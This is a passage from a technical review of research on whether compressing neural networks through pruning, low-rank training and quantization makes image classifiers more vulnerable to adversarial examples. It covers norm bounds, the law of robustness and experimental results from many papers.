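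Both matrices turn random noise of length 1 into an output of length roughly 1. In the concentrated matrix, on average only 4% of the noise's squared length falls in the four sensitive directions, where it is multiplied by 25, and 0.04 × 25 = 1. An attacker can instead choose a change of length 1 that points in one of those four directions, which the concentrated matrix stretches to length 5. The even matrix never magnifies any change, so concentrating the weights makes the worst case five times worse while leaving the response to random noise about the same.

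This only helps the attacker if the layer magnifies the clean image less than it magnifies the attack. If the image lies entirely in the four sensitive directions, the layer magnifies it fivefold too, and the attack stays the same size relative to the image.

### The bound for one layer

To measure compressibility, Barsbey and colleagues keep the k largest singular values and define ε as the discarded share of the total. They also measure how uneven the kept values are, using the spread β, which is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest kept value to the largest. The lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose a seventh of their total when cut to two entries, but β is 0.8 for the first list, where a single entry dominates, and 0 for the second.

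For an h-by-h matrix, the operator norm then satisfies

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k} \cdot \|W\|_F$$

The last factor, the Frobenius norm, measures the overall size of the weights, and the other factors describe how concentrated they are. The bound rises when fewer singular values dominate (smaller k), when the rest matter less (smaller ε) and when the dominant ones are more uneven (larger β). The bound is exact for the even matrix, at 1, but for the concentrated matrix it is 25, five times the true value. It can therefore exaggerate the danger most when a matrix is most compressible.

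Even a tight upper bound couldn't prove that a network is vulnerable, because it only limits how bad things can get. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also derive a lower bound:

$$\|W\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-h\varepsilon^2}{k}} \cdot \|W\|_F$$

This gives the correct values of 1 and 5 for the two example matrices, and it guarantees that a matrix like the concentrated one has a sensitive direction. But the guarantee no longer holds once ε reaches 1/√h, which is 10% for a layer 100 wide and 1.6% for one 4,096 wide, so in wide layers it covers only matrices that are almost exactly low-rank.

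When the budget caps the change to each pixel, a different operator norm matters: the largest sum of absolute weights in any one neuron. A neuron with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 has a sum of 1.0. If the attacker can move each input by 0.1 and matches the signs, the output moves by 0.1. The bound for this norm is

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\varepsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h\varepsilon_r}{k_\nu} \cdot \|W\|_F$$

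The terms marked ν mean the same as before, but apply to the list of neuron sums instead of the singular values. The terms marked r describe the weights inside each neuron. $k_r$ is the number of dominant weights, and $\varepsilon_r$ is the share of the neuron's length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) that lies outside those weights.

The bound rises when a few neurons dominate the layer but falls when a few weights dominate each neuron. A neuron's weight vector has the same length whether it contains 100 weights of 0.1 or a single weight of 1, but with 100 weights an attacker can move the output ten times as far by nudging all the inputs at once. Scattered zeros should therefore protect against this kind of attack, while dominant neurons should make the layer more vulnerable. In a small experiment, Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty encouraging scattered zeros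 did offset the harm from dominant neurons. The penalty gave no protection when a few singular values dominated, which is consistent with the bound for singular values because that bound has no term for the weights inside a neuron.

### From layers to a network

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A ReLU never makes a change larger, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' operator norms. Three layers with norms of 5 each could magnify a change by a factor of up to 125.

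Magnification can reach 125 only if the change leaving each layer points exactly in the next layer's most sensitive direction. If it points elsewhere, the next layer may shrink it. Barsbey and colleagues therefore multiply the product by an alignment term for neighbouring layers, which is near 1 when their dominant directions line up and smaller when they don't. They take the worst case over all patterns of active and inactive ReLUs.

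For a classifier with two classes, this leads to a limit on the harm an attack can do:

$$\text{loss under attack} \le \text{clean loss} + \delta \cdot \hat{L} \cdot \|C\|$$

Here δ is the perturbation budget, $\hat{L}$ is the bound on the Lipschitz constant up to the last hidden layer, and C holds the weights that turn that layer into a score. To test the formula, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the rank of the layers. The predicted gap between attacked and clean loss was about ten times too large, but its correlation with the measured gap was 0.947.

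That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks were built to differ in rank, and any quantity that rises steadily as rank falls would correlate strongly with the gap. The alignment terms followed no consistent pattern as compressibility increased, which suggests that the layer norms account for most of the agreement.

### Making networks compressible and attacking them

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on the MNIST handwritten digits. They added a penalty on the sum of the singular values (nuclear-norm regularization), which pushes the small ones toward zero. The penalty would also shrink the weights overall, so they reset the Frobenius norm to the same value after every training step. As they strengthened the penalty, the network stayed accurate when more of its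 singular values were pruned, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply.

They also checked whether the attacks worked as the argument predicts. In the compressible networks, the changes lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions and shifted the hidden layer further relative to the clean image. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, 100 attacks on the ordinary version used all the first 20 singular directions, while attacks on the compressible version concentrated on a few. PGD converged on the strongest direction within six steps. An attack without access to the gradient averaged random changes, weighting each by how much it raised the error. It also found the sensitive directions, after about 200 steps.

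The experiments on larger fully connected networks, with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and trained on CIFAR-10, used two methods that engineers use in practice: group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole neurons toward zero, and low-rank training, which keeps each layer factorized from the start. Both methods lowered accuracy under attack, in absolute terms and relative to clean accuracy. The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18 and two other image networks, although light group lasso slightly raised the robustness of some of them before heavier penalties lowered it. It also held under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

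Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained transformers with increasing group lasso penalties. They used CIFAR-10 for a ViT and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, for a Swin Transformer.

| Penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
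| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

In the Swin column, clean accuracy barely changes while accuracy under attack drops by more than three quarters, so a general decline in ability can't explain the loss. The lightest penalties, though, cause almost no loss.

The effect also carries over to tasks the network never trained on. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, became easier to attack on ImageNet after fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10. The new classifier was easier to fool when the frozen part was more compressible. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but compressible networks still did worse than ordinary ones.

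Weights can also become concentrated without a penalty designed to concentrate them. When Barsbey and colleagues raised the learning rate, a setting in all ordinary training, robustness improved at first and then fell as the weights became concentrated in fewer neurons.

### One change that fools the network on many images

If a layer has the same few sensitive directions for every input, an attacker may be able to reuse one change across many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that adding a single, nearly invisible pattern to natural images can make a classifier mislabel most of them. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) linked these patterns to singular values. They took the matrix that describes how a hidden layer responds to small changes in the pixels and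 computed the direction it magnifies most. Using only 64 images, they built patterns that fooled classifiers on more than 60% of a set of 50,000 images.

Barsbey and colleagues used universal perturbations to separate the effect of concentrated weights from that of large weights. In one series of networks they increased the group lasso penalty while holding the Frobenius norm fixed, and in another they raised the Frobenius norm with no sparsity penalty. Both series became easier to fool with changes tailored to each image, but only the networks with concentrated weights became easier to fool with a universal perturbation. The argument predicts this, because larger weights magnify changes in every direction, not mainly in a few directions that work for all images.

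The result also held in ResNet-18. In a test of the reverse effect, networks trained against universal perturbations ended up with a much smaller spread among their dominant neurons than networks trained against ordinary attacks. These results are the best evidence for the mechanism, since general fragility would not explain either pattern. However, the researchers searched for universal perturbations with a crude single-step method, and a stronger search might find some in the large-weight networks too.

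### Low-rank training and uneven singular values

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*. They looked at the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which limits how much a layer can magnify an attack relative to the clean input. During low-rank training on MNIST, the condition numbers rose far above those of a full-size network. Their explanation is that some of the remaining singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

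Their remedy is that after each training step, they reset any singular value outside a narrow band. The table shows results for VGG16, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The attack takes a single step, with a budget of about 1.5 on the 0–255 colour scale.

| Training method | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Low-rank, three existing methods | 80% | 84.4–88.5% | 28.8–32.3% |
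| Low-rank, singular values equal | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| Low-rank, singular values within 10% | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| Low-rank, singular values equal | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Low-rank, singular values within 10% | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Full-size, singular values equal (better of two methods) | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |

Low-rank training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 7 points and accuracy under attack by 14 to 18, and evening out the singular values recovered most of the difference. However, the condition number doesn't predict the ranking within the table. With half the weights removed, equal singular values did 10 points worse than slightly unequal ones, and in a full-size network they brought no improvement, although they minimize the condition number and so should always be safest.

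The concentrated matrix from the earlier example also does worse by operator norm than by condition number. Savostianova and colleagues leave out singular values of zero, so its condition number is 5/5 = 1, as good as that of the even matrix. This comparison is fair if clean images lie in the four directions the layer keeps. But if much of an image lies in the 96 directions the layer discards, little of the image gets through, and an attack in the other four can easily overwhelm it.

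In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) repeated the comparison on aerial photographs with a gentler penalty on uneven singular values. In one layer of VGG16, ordinary training gave 128 singular values between 0.94 and 1.86, and low-rank training gave 64 between 0.82 and 2.78. The two networks' clean accuracies were within half a percentage point, but a single-step attack left the ordinary network with 55.0% accuracy and the low-rank one with 43.4%. With the penalty, a network with 96% of its parameters removed scored 53.3%. The penalty helped a vision transformer less. Low-rank training reduced its accuracy under attack from 89.7% to 62.5%, and the penalty raised it only to 69.9%.

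These comparisons support the idea that the number of parameters matters less than how evenly the layers use them, at least for VGG16. Both groups used single-step attacks, so their reported accuracies under attack are probably too high, and stronger attacks could change the differences between methods.

### Large norms in robust networks

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, object to judging robustness by layer norms. Large layer norms don't have to give the network a large Lipschitz constant. For example, a network can multiply its input by 1,000, apply a ReLU, multiply by −1,000 and apply another ReLU. Its output is always zero, so no attack can change it. And a large Lipschitz constant may come from regions of the input space that contain no images, while robustness depends on how sharply the network responds near real inputs.

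Researchers tested this argument by penalizing large norms in four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The strongest weight decay raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.3% but lowered its accuracy under a very small attack from 37.0% to 28.2%. Limiting the singular values directly gave mixed results. A limit of 1.5 raised ResNet-18's accuracy under attack to 43.2%, while a limit of 0.5 lowered another network's from 60.2% to 48.8%. Adversarially trained networks resist attack far better, yet the norms of their layers were at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

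One problem is that norms depend on scale. Multiplying a network's final scores by ten makes its Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but the highest score stays the highest, so every attack succeeds or fails as before. We therefore learn little from comparing the norms of two networks unless we also know how far apart their scores are. Barsbey and colleagues make a narrower claim, since they hold the overall size of the weights fixed, or use a penalty that doesn't depend on it, and vary only how concentrated the weights are. The weight-decay result may even support their claim. Stevinson and colleagues found that strong weight decay squeezes a network's activations into fewer directions, so it could make the weights both smaller and more concentrated.

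To address the point about local behaviour, Barsbey and colleagues measured how much attacks on 1,000 test images changed the hidden layer's activations. This local sensitivity rose and fell with their global bound, but they measured it in the small digit networks, where the bound was most likely to work.

Layer norms can also understate a network's sensitivity to small changes. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalization can grow exponentially with depth even if no weight matrix magnifies anything. Batch normalization rescales each activation by its typical size across a batch of inputs. This can magnify a faint component that the clean input lacks, and repeating it at every layer makes the component large. As they predicted, noise that added new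 directions to an image lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's own directions. Their proof assumes rescaling by the current batch, whereas classifiers in use normally apply fixed averages from training, so the worst case may not arise in practice. Even so, Barsbey and colleagues' theorem covers only plain fully connected networks, and their results for ResNet-18, which uses batch normalization, are only experimental.

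### What pruning itself does

In most of these experiments, Barsbey and colleagues attacked networks that they had made easy to prune but hadn't yet pruned. Deleting a layer's small singular values doesn't change its operator norm, which is the largest singular value. For example, cutting the even matrix down to four singular values would leave its operator norm at 1, although the layer would lose most of the information it carries. The sensitive directions come from training that favours a few neurons or directions, and they remain in the smaller network after pruning.

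Barsbey and colleagues tested this by pruning two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, an ordinary one and one made compressible by training with a group lasso penalty. Before pruning, the ordinary network was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. With heavier pruning, it lost accuracy quickly on both, and the compressible network overtook it. The pruned compressible network never matched the unpruned ordinary one. An engineer who needs a much smaller network may therefore get a more robust one by training for compressibility first, even though this weakens the full-size version.

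Retraining after pruning made the problem worse. Clean accuracy held up much better than accuracy under attack, even when the retraining included attacked images. The explanation Savostianova and colleagues gave for low-rank training could apply here too, with the surviving weights growing unevenly as they compensate for the deleted ones. If so, the usual practice of retraining a network after pruning can create a weakness that pruning alone would not.

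Some of the damage is avoidable. Barsbey and colleagues improved robustness after pruning by letting the number of neurons removed vary between layers, so that each layer lost the same share of its total weight, and by penalizing differences among the largest 5% of neurons during training. Penalizing alignment between neighbouring layers also helped.

They suggest combining moderate pruning or factorization with quantization or distillation, because they think the main danger is concentrating a layer's weights in a few places. Quantization rounds every weight slightly, which doesn't tend to concentrate them. If the rounding errors behave like random noise a tenth as large as the weights, they could raise the operator norm of a large square matrix by about a fifth at most, compared with the fivefold difference in the earlier example, although small increases could add up over many layers.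 Distillation doesn't in itself require a few neurons to dominate, but a student that is too narrow for the task might still concentrate its weights, as low-rank networks do.

Barsbey and colleagues tested neither method, and all their experiments use image classifiers. Their limit on the harm from an attack is proportional to the perturbation budget, so it doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which normally have no such budget. A compressible chat model might still respond too strongly to small changes in wording.

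## The argument that robust functions need more parameters

The capacity argument depends only on how many parameters a network has, unlike the interference and compressibility arguments, which depend on how its features or weights are arranged. It began with Mądry and colleagues, who trained networks of increasing size to resist attacks on the MNIST digits. Robust accuracy stayed near 10%, no better than guessing, until the networks had about 200,000 parameters. It then jumped to about 90%, and rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million. A few years later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a mathematical reason to expect a similar link between size and robustness.

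### The law of robustness

Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples, each a list of d numbers, and the labels contain some random error. If the network fits the training data so closely that it has memorized part of that error, then its Lipschitz constant (the most it can magnify a change in its input) is very likely to satisfy

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

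Here σ² is the noise level and ε is how far the training error is below it. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. √(nd/p) is therefore about 1 for a network with 47 million parameters, 3.16 for one with 4.7 million and 10 for one with 470,000. Whatever the starting size, halving p raises the lower bound by a factor of 1.41, and dividing p by ten raises it by a factor of 3.16. Fitting n labels without requiring smoothness takes about n parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes up to d times as many.

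A simple construction shows that this requirement could not be much stricter. It places a smooth bump on every training image, as high as the image's label, and adds up the bumps. Random points in many dimensions lie far apart, so the bumps hardly overlap and the sum stays smooth. Storing all the images and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 47.1 million for MNIST. Under the law's assumptions, no network can fit noisy labels smoothly with many fewer parameters than the number needed to store the training set.

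### The assumptions and the proof

The first assumption is label noise. Suppose that labels are +1 or −1, and that an image whose label should be +1 has the label −1 with probability 5%. The best prediction for that image is 0.9, with an average squared error of 0.19, which is σ². A network whose training error is 0.09 must have memorized some of the wrong labels, and its ε is 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10. Without noise, the law could not hold in general, because the task might be trivial. If the label were the image's average brightness, for example, a smooth function with one parameter would fit every example. Real datasets do contain wrong labels, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a count of about 3.3%. Bubeck and Sellke also suggest, more loosely, treating the hard part of a task as noise.

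Isoperimetry is an assumption about how the inputs are spread out. It requires that a function with Lipschitz constant L be nearly constant across most of them:

$$P\big(|f(x) - \text{average}| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

With d = 784, c = 1 and inputs of typical length 1, a function with L = 10 can differ from its average by 1 or more on at most 4% of inputs. With L = 1, that share is negligible. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of several of them. It is unclear how well photographs satisfy it.

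The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips and the network fits all of them:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. It has to output +1 on some inputs and −1 on others, but its outputs cluster around a single value. One of the two outputs must therefore be rare, with a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. About half of the n examples need the rare output, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ (leaving out constants).
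3. Training chooses among many functions. If there are N of them, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large, or $e^{\log N - nd/L^2}$. This is negligible unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. To count the functions, round every parameter to one of K values, finely enough that the outputs barely change. Then N is $K^p$, and log N is p log K. Putting this into step 3 gives L ≥ √(nd / (p log K)), which is the law.

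Step 4 uses the last assumption, bounded weights, because no finite grid covers weights of unlimited size. A huge weight can also magnify the distant decimal places of another weight, which lets one number store as much information as many. Bubeck and Sellke proved that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that two-layer ReLU networks obey it up to a logarithmic factor, even with unlimited weights. Each neuron in a two-layer network puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel, so a smooth function has only gentle creases, however large the weights.

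### How many dimensions the data really has

MNIST images have 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways. Published estimates put their intrinsic dimension slightly above 10. Bubeck and Sellke allow for a range of about 15 to 150, which puts nd between 0.9 and 9 million. Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust between 200,000 and 3 million parameters, which overlaps with this range. If d were 784, the 3-million-parameter network would be about 16 times too small.

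Bubeck and Sellke rightly call this comparison highly speculative. The law is about training error and changes of limited total length, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on new images and limited the change to each pixel separately.

Halving p raises the floor by a factor of 1.41 whatever the intrinsic dimension, but the dimension determines whether the floor matters. On inputs of length 1, any function that outputs both −1 and +1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so a floor below 1 adds no constraint. At d = 784, a network with 10 million parameters already has fewer than the 47 million needed to bring the floor down to 1, and every cut raises it further. At d = 15, the same network could lose 90% of its parameters before nd/p reached 1.

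Whether the law shows that ImageNet classifiers are too small depends on the effective dimension of the images, which is not settled. Bubeck and Sellke guess that it is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in an image, and infer that robust classifiers need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks then had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions. With 14 million images, this gives only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had.

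### What the floor means for a compressed network

The law limits how smooth a network can be, but a real network may be far less smooth than its size allows. Compressing such a network lowers the maximum smoothness it could have, but doesn't necessarily make it less smooth.

The proven floor is also very low. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) states every constant, without trying to optimize them. If a network with a million parameters exactly fits random binary labels on Gaussian data of MNIST's size, these constants guarantee a floor of less than 0.01, while any function that fits both labels needs at least 1. The argument therefore rests on how the floor scales with p, and on the hope that real networks scale the same way.

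The law also doesn't apply to a network that hasn't memorized noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could avoid its conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Compression might have a similar effect. If pruning removes a network's fit to the mislabelled examples but keeps the general pattern, the pruned network no longer needs the higher minimum number of parameters.

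The main theorem does not directly account for quantization, because it counts parameters rather than bits. But its counting step works for any finite set of networks, and p weights of b bits each allow at most $2^{pb}$ networks. By that count, going from 16 bits to 4 doubles the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, as much as deleting three quarters of the weights would. The actual Lipschitz constant may hardly change, since rounding changes each weight only slightly.

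In a pruned network, the pattern of zeros can store information about the training data, as the surviving weights do. If 50,000 of a million weights survive, there are about $2^{286{,}000}$ possible patterns, enough to store 5.7 bits per surviving weight. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) proved a version of the law in which p is replaced, up to logarithmic factors, by the number of surviving weights plus the pattern's information about the data. A network pruned after training can therefore have a lower floor than an equally sparse one whose zeros were chosen at random. In their experiments, networks pruned with the help of training had more capacity than equally sparse ones pruned before training.

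Distillation offers no escape. A student's floor depends on its own size, and the size of the teacher enters only through a logarithm.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Wu and colleagues proved, without assuming isoperimetry, that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. This bound lacks the factor d, so it requires only about 60,000 parameters for MNIST instead of 47 million. Wu and colleagues think this fits practice better, since networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10's 50,000 images robustly. Their bound leaves open whether n parameters are enough.

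They also found a second lower bound on steepness, of order $n^{1/d}$, that holds for any number of parameters. When many examples lie in few dimensions, some with conflicting labels are close together, and any function that fits them all has to be steep. Ignoring constants, the bound for MNIST is 1.01 at 784 dimensions and 3.0 at 10. A low intrinsic dimension therefore weakens the argument that size matters, but it also makes noisy labels harder to fit smoothly at any size.

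Peter's extensions relax other assumptions and keep the √(nd/p) scaling. One covers data that arrives in a sequence, where each example depends on the one before. Another covers networks with several outputs, where the lower bound falls by a factor of at most the square root of the number of outputs, or about 3.2 for ten digits. A third uses the average cloud in a mixture instead of the worst one. The last allows data that is less tightly concentrated than isoperimetry requires, but only if the network is small relative to the dataset. With Peter's constants, this condition excludes networks with more than about a million parameters on MNIST.

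All these results concern the fit to training data, but robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and shows that a smooth network that has memorized noise must have a larger error under attack on new data than on its training data. In the example with a noise level of 0.19 and a training error of 0.09, the gap between the two errors is at least 0.03 for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and attacks of length 0.1. The paper's general bound on the Lipschitz constant is again of order $n^{1/d}$. For functions with small error, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. Since these results cover all functions of a given smoothness, whatever their size, they don't show that a compressed network generalizes worse under attack.

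In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) adapt the argument to classifiers. Because Lipschitz constants change when scores are rescaled, they instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. They prove that, for a network that fits the training data below the noise level, this distance is at most of order √(log N / (nd)) in high dimensions, where N is again the number of possible networks. They note that the result covers quantized networks. They also trained fully connected networks, 128 to 2,048 neurons wide, to at least 99% training accuracy and enlarged the attack on each input until the prediction changed. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, so they are weak evidence about accurate classifiers.

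In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) drop the assumption of noise. They study how many parameters a ReLU network needs to memorize any N examples and keep the right answer within some radius of each. The largest possible radius is half the distance between the closest two examples with different labels. When the radius is a tiny fraction of this maximum, about √N parameters are enough whether or not the network has to be robust. For a larger fraction ρ, some datasets require a first layer at least ρ²d neurons wide, where d is the number of input dimensions (if there are more examples than dimensions). At MNIST's 784 dimensions, that is 8 neurons for ρ = 0.1, 196 for 0.5 and about 635 for 0.9. If the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately, some datasets require 784 neurons for any ρ above 0.5. Compression can take a network below such a threshold by removing neurons,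 but not by rounding weights. These thresholds are for worst-case datasets, and real images may need far fewer neurons.

### Size and robust accuracy in trained classifiers

The most detailed measurements come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained eight CIFAR-10 classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 colour scale. For a given quality of training images, their formula for the loss is

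$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. A larger network always lowers the first term, as the capacity argument predicts, but by less and less. With good artificial images, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

Bartoldson and colleagues used this formula to choose their settings and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time. They also found that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69%, while a network with 79 million parameters and the same training compute scored 71.59%. They estimate that a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. Training a smaller network for longer can therefore avoid much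 of the penalty for its size, but shrinking a finished network doesn't automatically bring that benefit.

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a best result of 75.28% on the same test, and its newest entries date from 2024. The leading network has the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best, so the extra 1.6 points didn't come from a larger architecture. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the robustness of adversarially trained models does not increase in proportion to their size.

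Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. Three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network, and their performance implied that human accuracy is also about 90%. They judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, so some of the remaining errors are due to the images rather than the network.

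These experiments support the claim that capacity helps, but they don't confirm the law. For a fixed p, the law's floor rises with n, so more training data should make smoothness harder to achieve, but tens of millions of extra images made the classifiers more robust. The likely reason is that a network can't memorize the noise in so many examples, so the law no longer applies to it. If so, something else must explain why the larger classifiers do better, perhaps the more complicated boundary that Mądry and colleagues had in mind.

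### When extra width fails to help

Extra width can lower robustness if the training budget is fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, at the previous record holder's training budget, robust accuracy fell as networks grew, because a larger network uses up the budget after training on fewer images.

Peter describes a 2023 result by Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli on random-features models, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stay fragile however wide they are. Some models in a different simplified class, which approximates very wide networks whose weights barely change during training, become robust once p reaches about nd. Parameters that training can't adjust to the data may therefore add nothing to robustness, and removing them would do little harm.

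The law probably tells us little about language models. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that it may apply because these models have enough capacity to reach a training loss near zero. But LLaMA-7B has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens (words or word pieces), or about 150 per parameter. Wu and colleagues showed that fitting n examples below the noise level by a margin ε requires on the order of nε² parameters, so a model with so little capacity per token can't memorize much of the noise in its training text. Safety training uses far fewer examples, which a large model could memorize. But nd may already be so small compared with p in safety training that the law's lower bound would remain too low to matter after moderate compression.

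## The argument that compression protects, and the record in image classifiers

The interference, compressibility and capacity arguments all give reasons to expect compression to make networks easier to attack, but it could also make them harder to attack. Compression may delete the weights that attacks rely on, rounding may cancel small changes to the input before they spread through the network, and a damaged model may be unable to follow a complicated attack. Most early experiments used image classifiers, and their results seemed to contradict one another.

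### Deleting what the label doesn't need

A network with far more weights than its task requires can use the spare ones to memorize incidental details of its training images. Pruning leaves fewer weights for this, so it acts as a form of regularization, the general term for anything that discourages such memorization. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, suggest why pruning might also make attacks harder. On one account, adversarial examples lie in "blind spots", regions of the input space that the training images hardly cover. If the least important weights mainly affect the network's behavior in those regions, light pruning removes more of the blind spots than of what the network has learned.

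An older idea from information theory points the same way. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, is a rule for choosing a representation Z of an input X in order to predict a label Y:

$$\max_Z \; I(Z;Y) - \beta \, I(Z;X)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the penalty on bits about the input. Suppose photographs show four kinds of animal in eight kinds of lighting, with every combination equally common. Telling all 32 combinations apart takes 5 bits, but naming the animal takes 2, so the ideal representation discards the 3 bits about lighting. Altering the apparent lighting then has no effect on the output, because that information never reaches the later layers.

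But the rule keeps anything that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for a person to see. If a faint texture goes with one animal in 95% of ordinary photographs, the representation should keep it, and an attacker can fake it with small changes to the image. Deleting parameters also doesn't guarantee that less information gets through. Compressing a representation can also increase vulnerability. In vision-language models, a component called the projector turns image features into inputs for the language model, and some projectors compress those features. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* that compressed projectors made these models substantially more vulnerable, even to attackers who knew little about the model's structure.

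The most striking evidence that deleting weights can remove weaknesses comes from Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*. They started with a VGG16 classifier that had only ordinary training and got every attacked CIFAR-10 image wrong, and searched for the best half of its weights to delete. With the remaining weights unchanged, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained VGG16. However, the search used attacked images to choose the weights, which makes it a kind of adversarial training. As Kumar and colleagues showed, a pattern of zeros can hold a lot of information about the training data. There is no particular reason to expect pruning without attacked images to find such a pattern.

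*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning improved robustness without training on attacked images. The method trains a classifier on pictures in several styles and removes the weights whose gradients disagree between styles. The pruned networks resisted single-step attacks and PGD better than the full networks did, and under PGD their advantage grew as the attack got stronger, until both failed. One hypothesis is that attackers exploit the same weights that are sensitive to style, but sensitivity to style need not imply sensitivity to attacks.

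### Rounding away small changes

Suppose a layer rounds its activations to the nearest 0.1, and an attacker shifts each one by 0.02. An activation of 0.32 becomes 0.34, and both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. But an activation of 0.34 becomes 0.36, and these round to 0.3 and 0.4, so rounding turns a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1.

If activations are equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels 0.1 apart, a shift of 0.02 pushes one in five across a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. The Euclidean length of the total change more than doubles, because it gives large changes more weight than small ones. An attacker who knows the network can also target the activations closest to a boundary. Rounding therefore protects reliably only when changes are too small to push any activation across a boundary.

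In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found that this condition fails in ordinary quantized classifiers, which were easier to attack than full-precision ones. The layers can magnify a small change. If each layer multiplies it by 1.5, a change of 0.02 reaches 0.1 after four layers, a full step between levels, and rounding then adds to the damage. They penalized layers that magnify changes. With this penalty keeping changes small, the quantized networks resisted attacks better than their full-precision counterparts.

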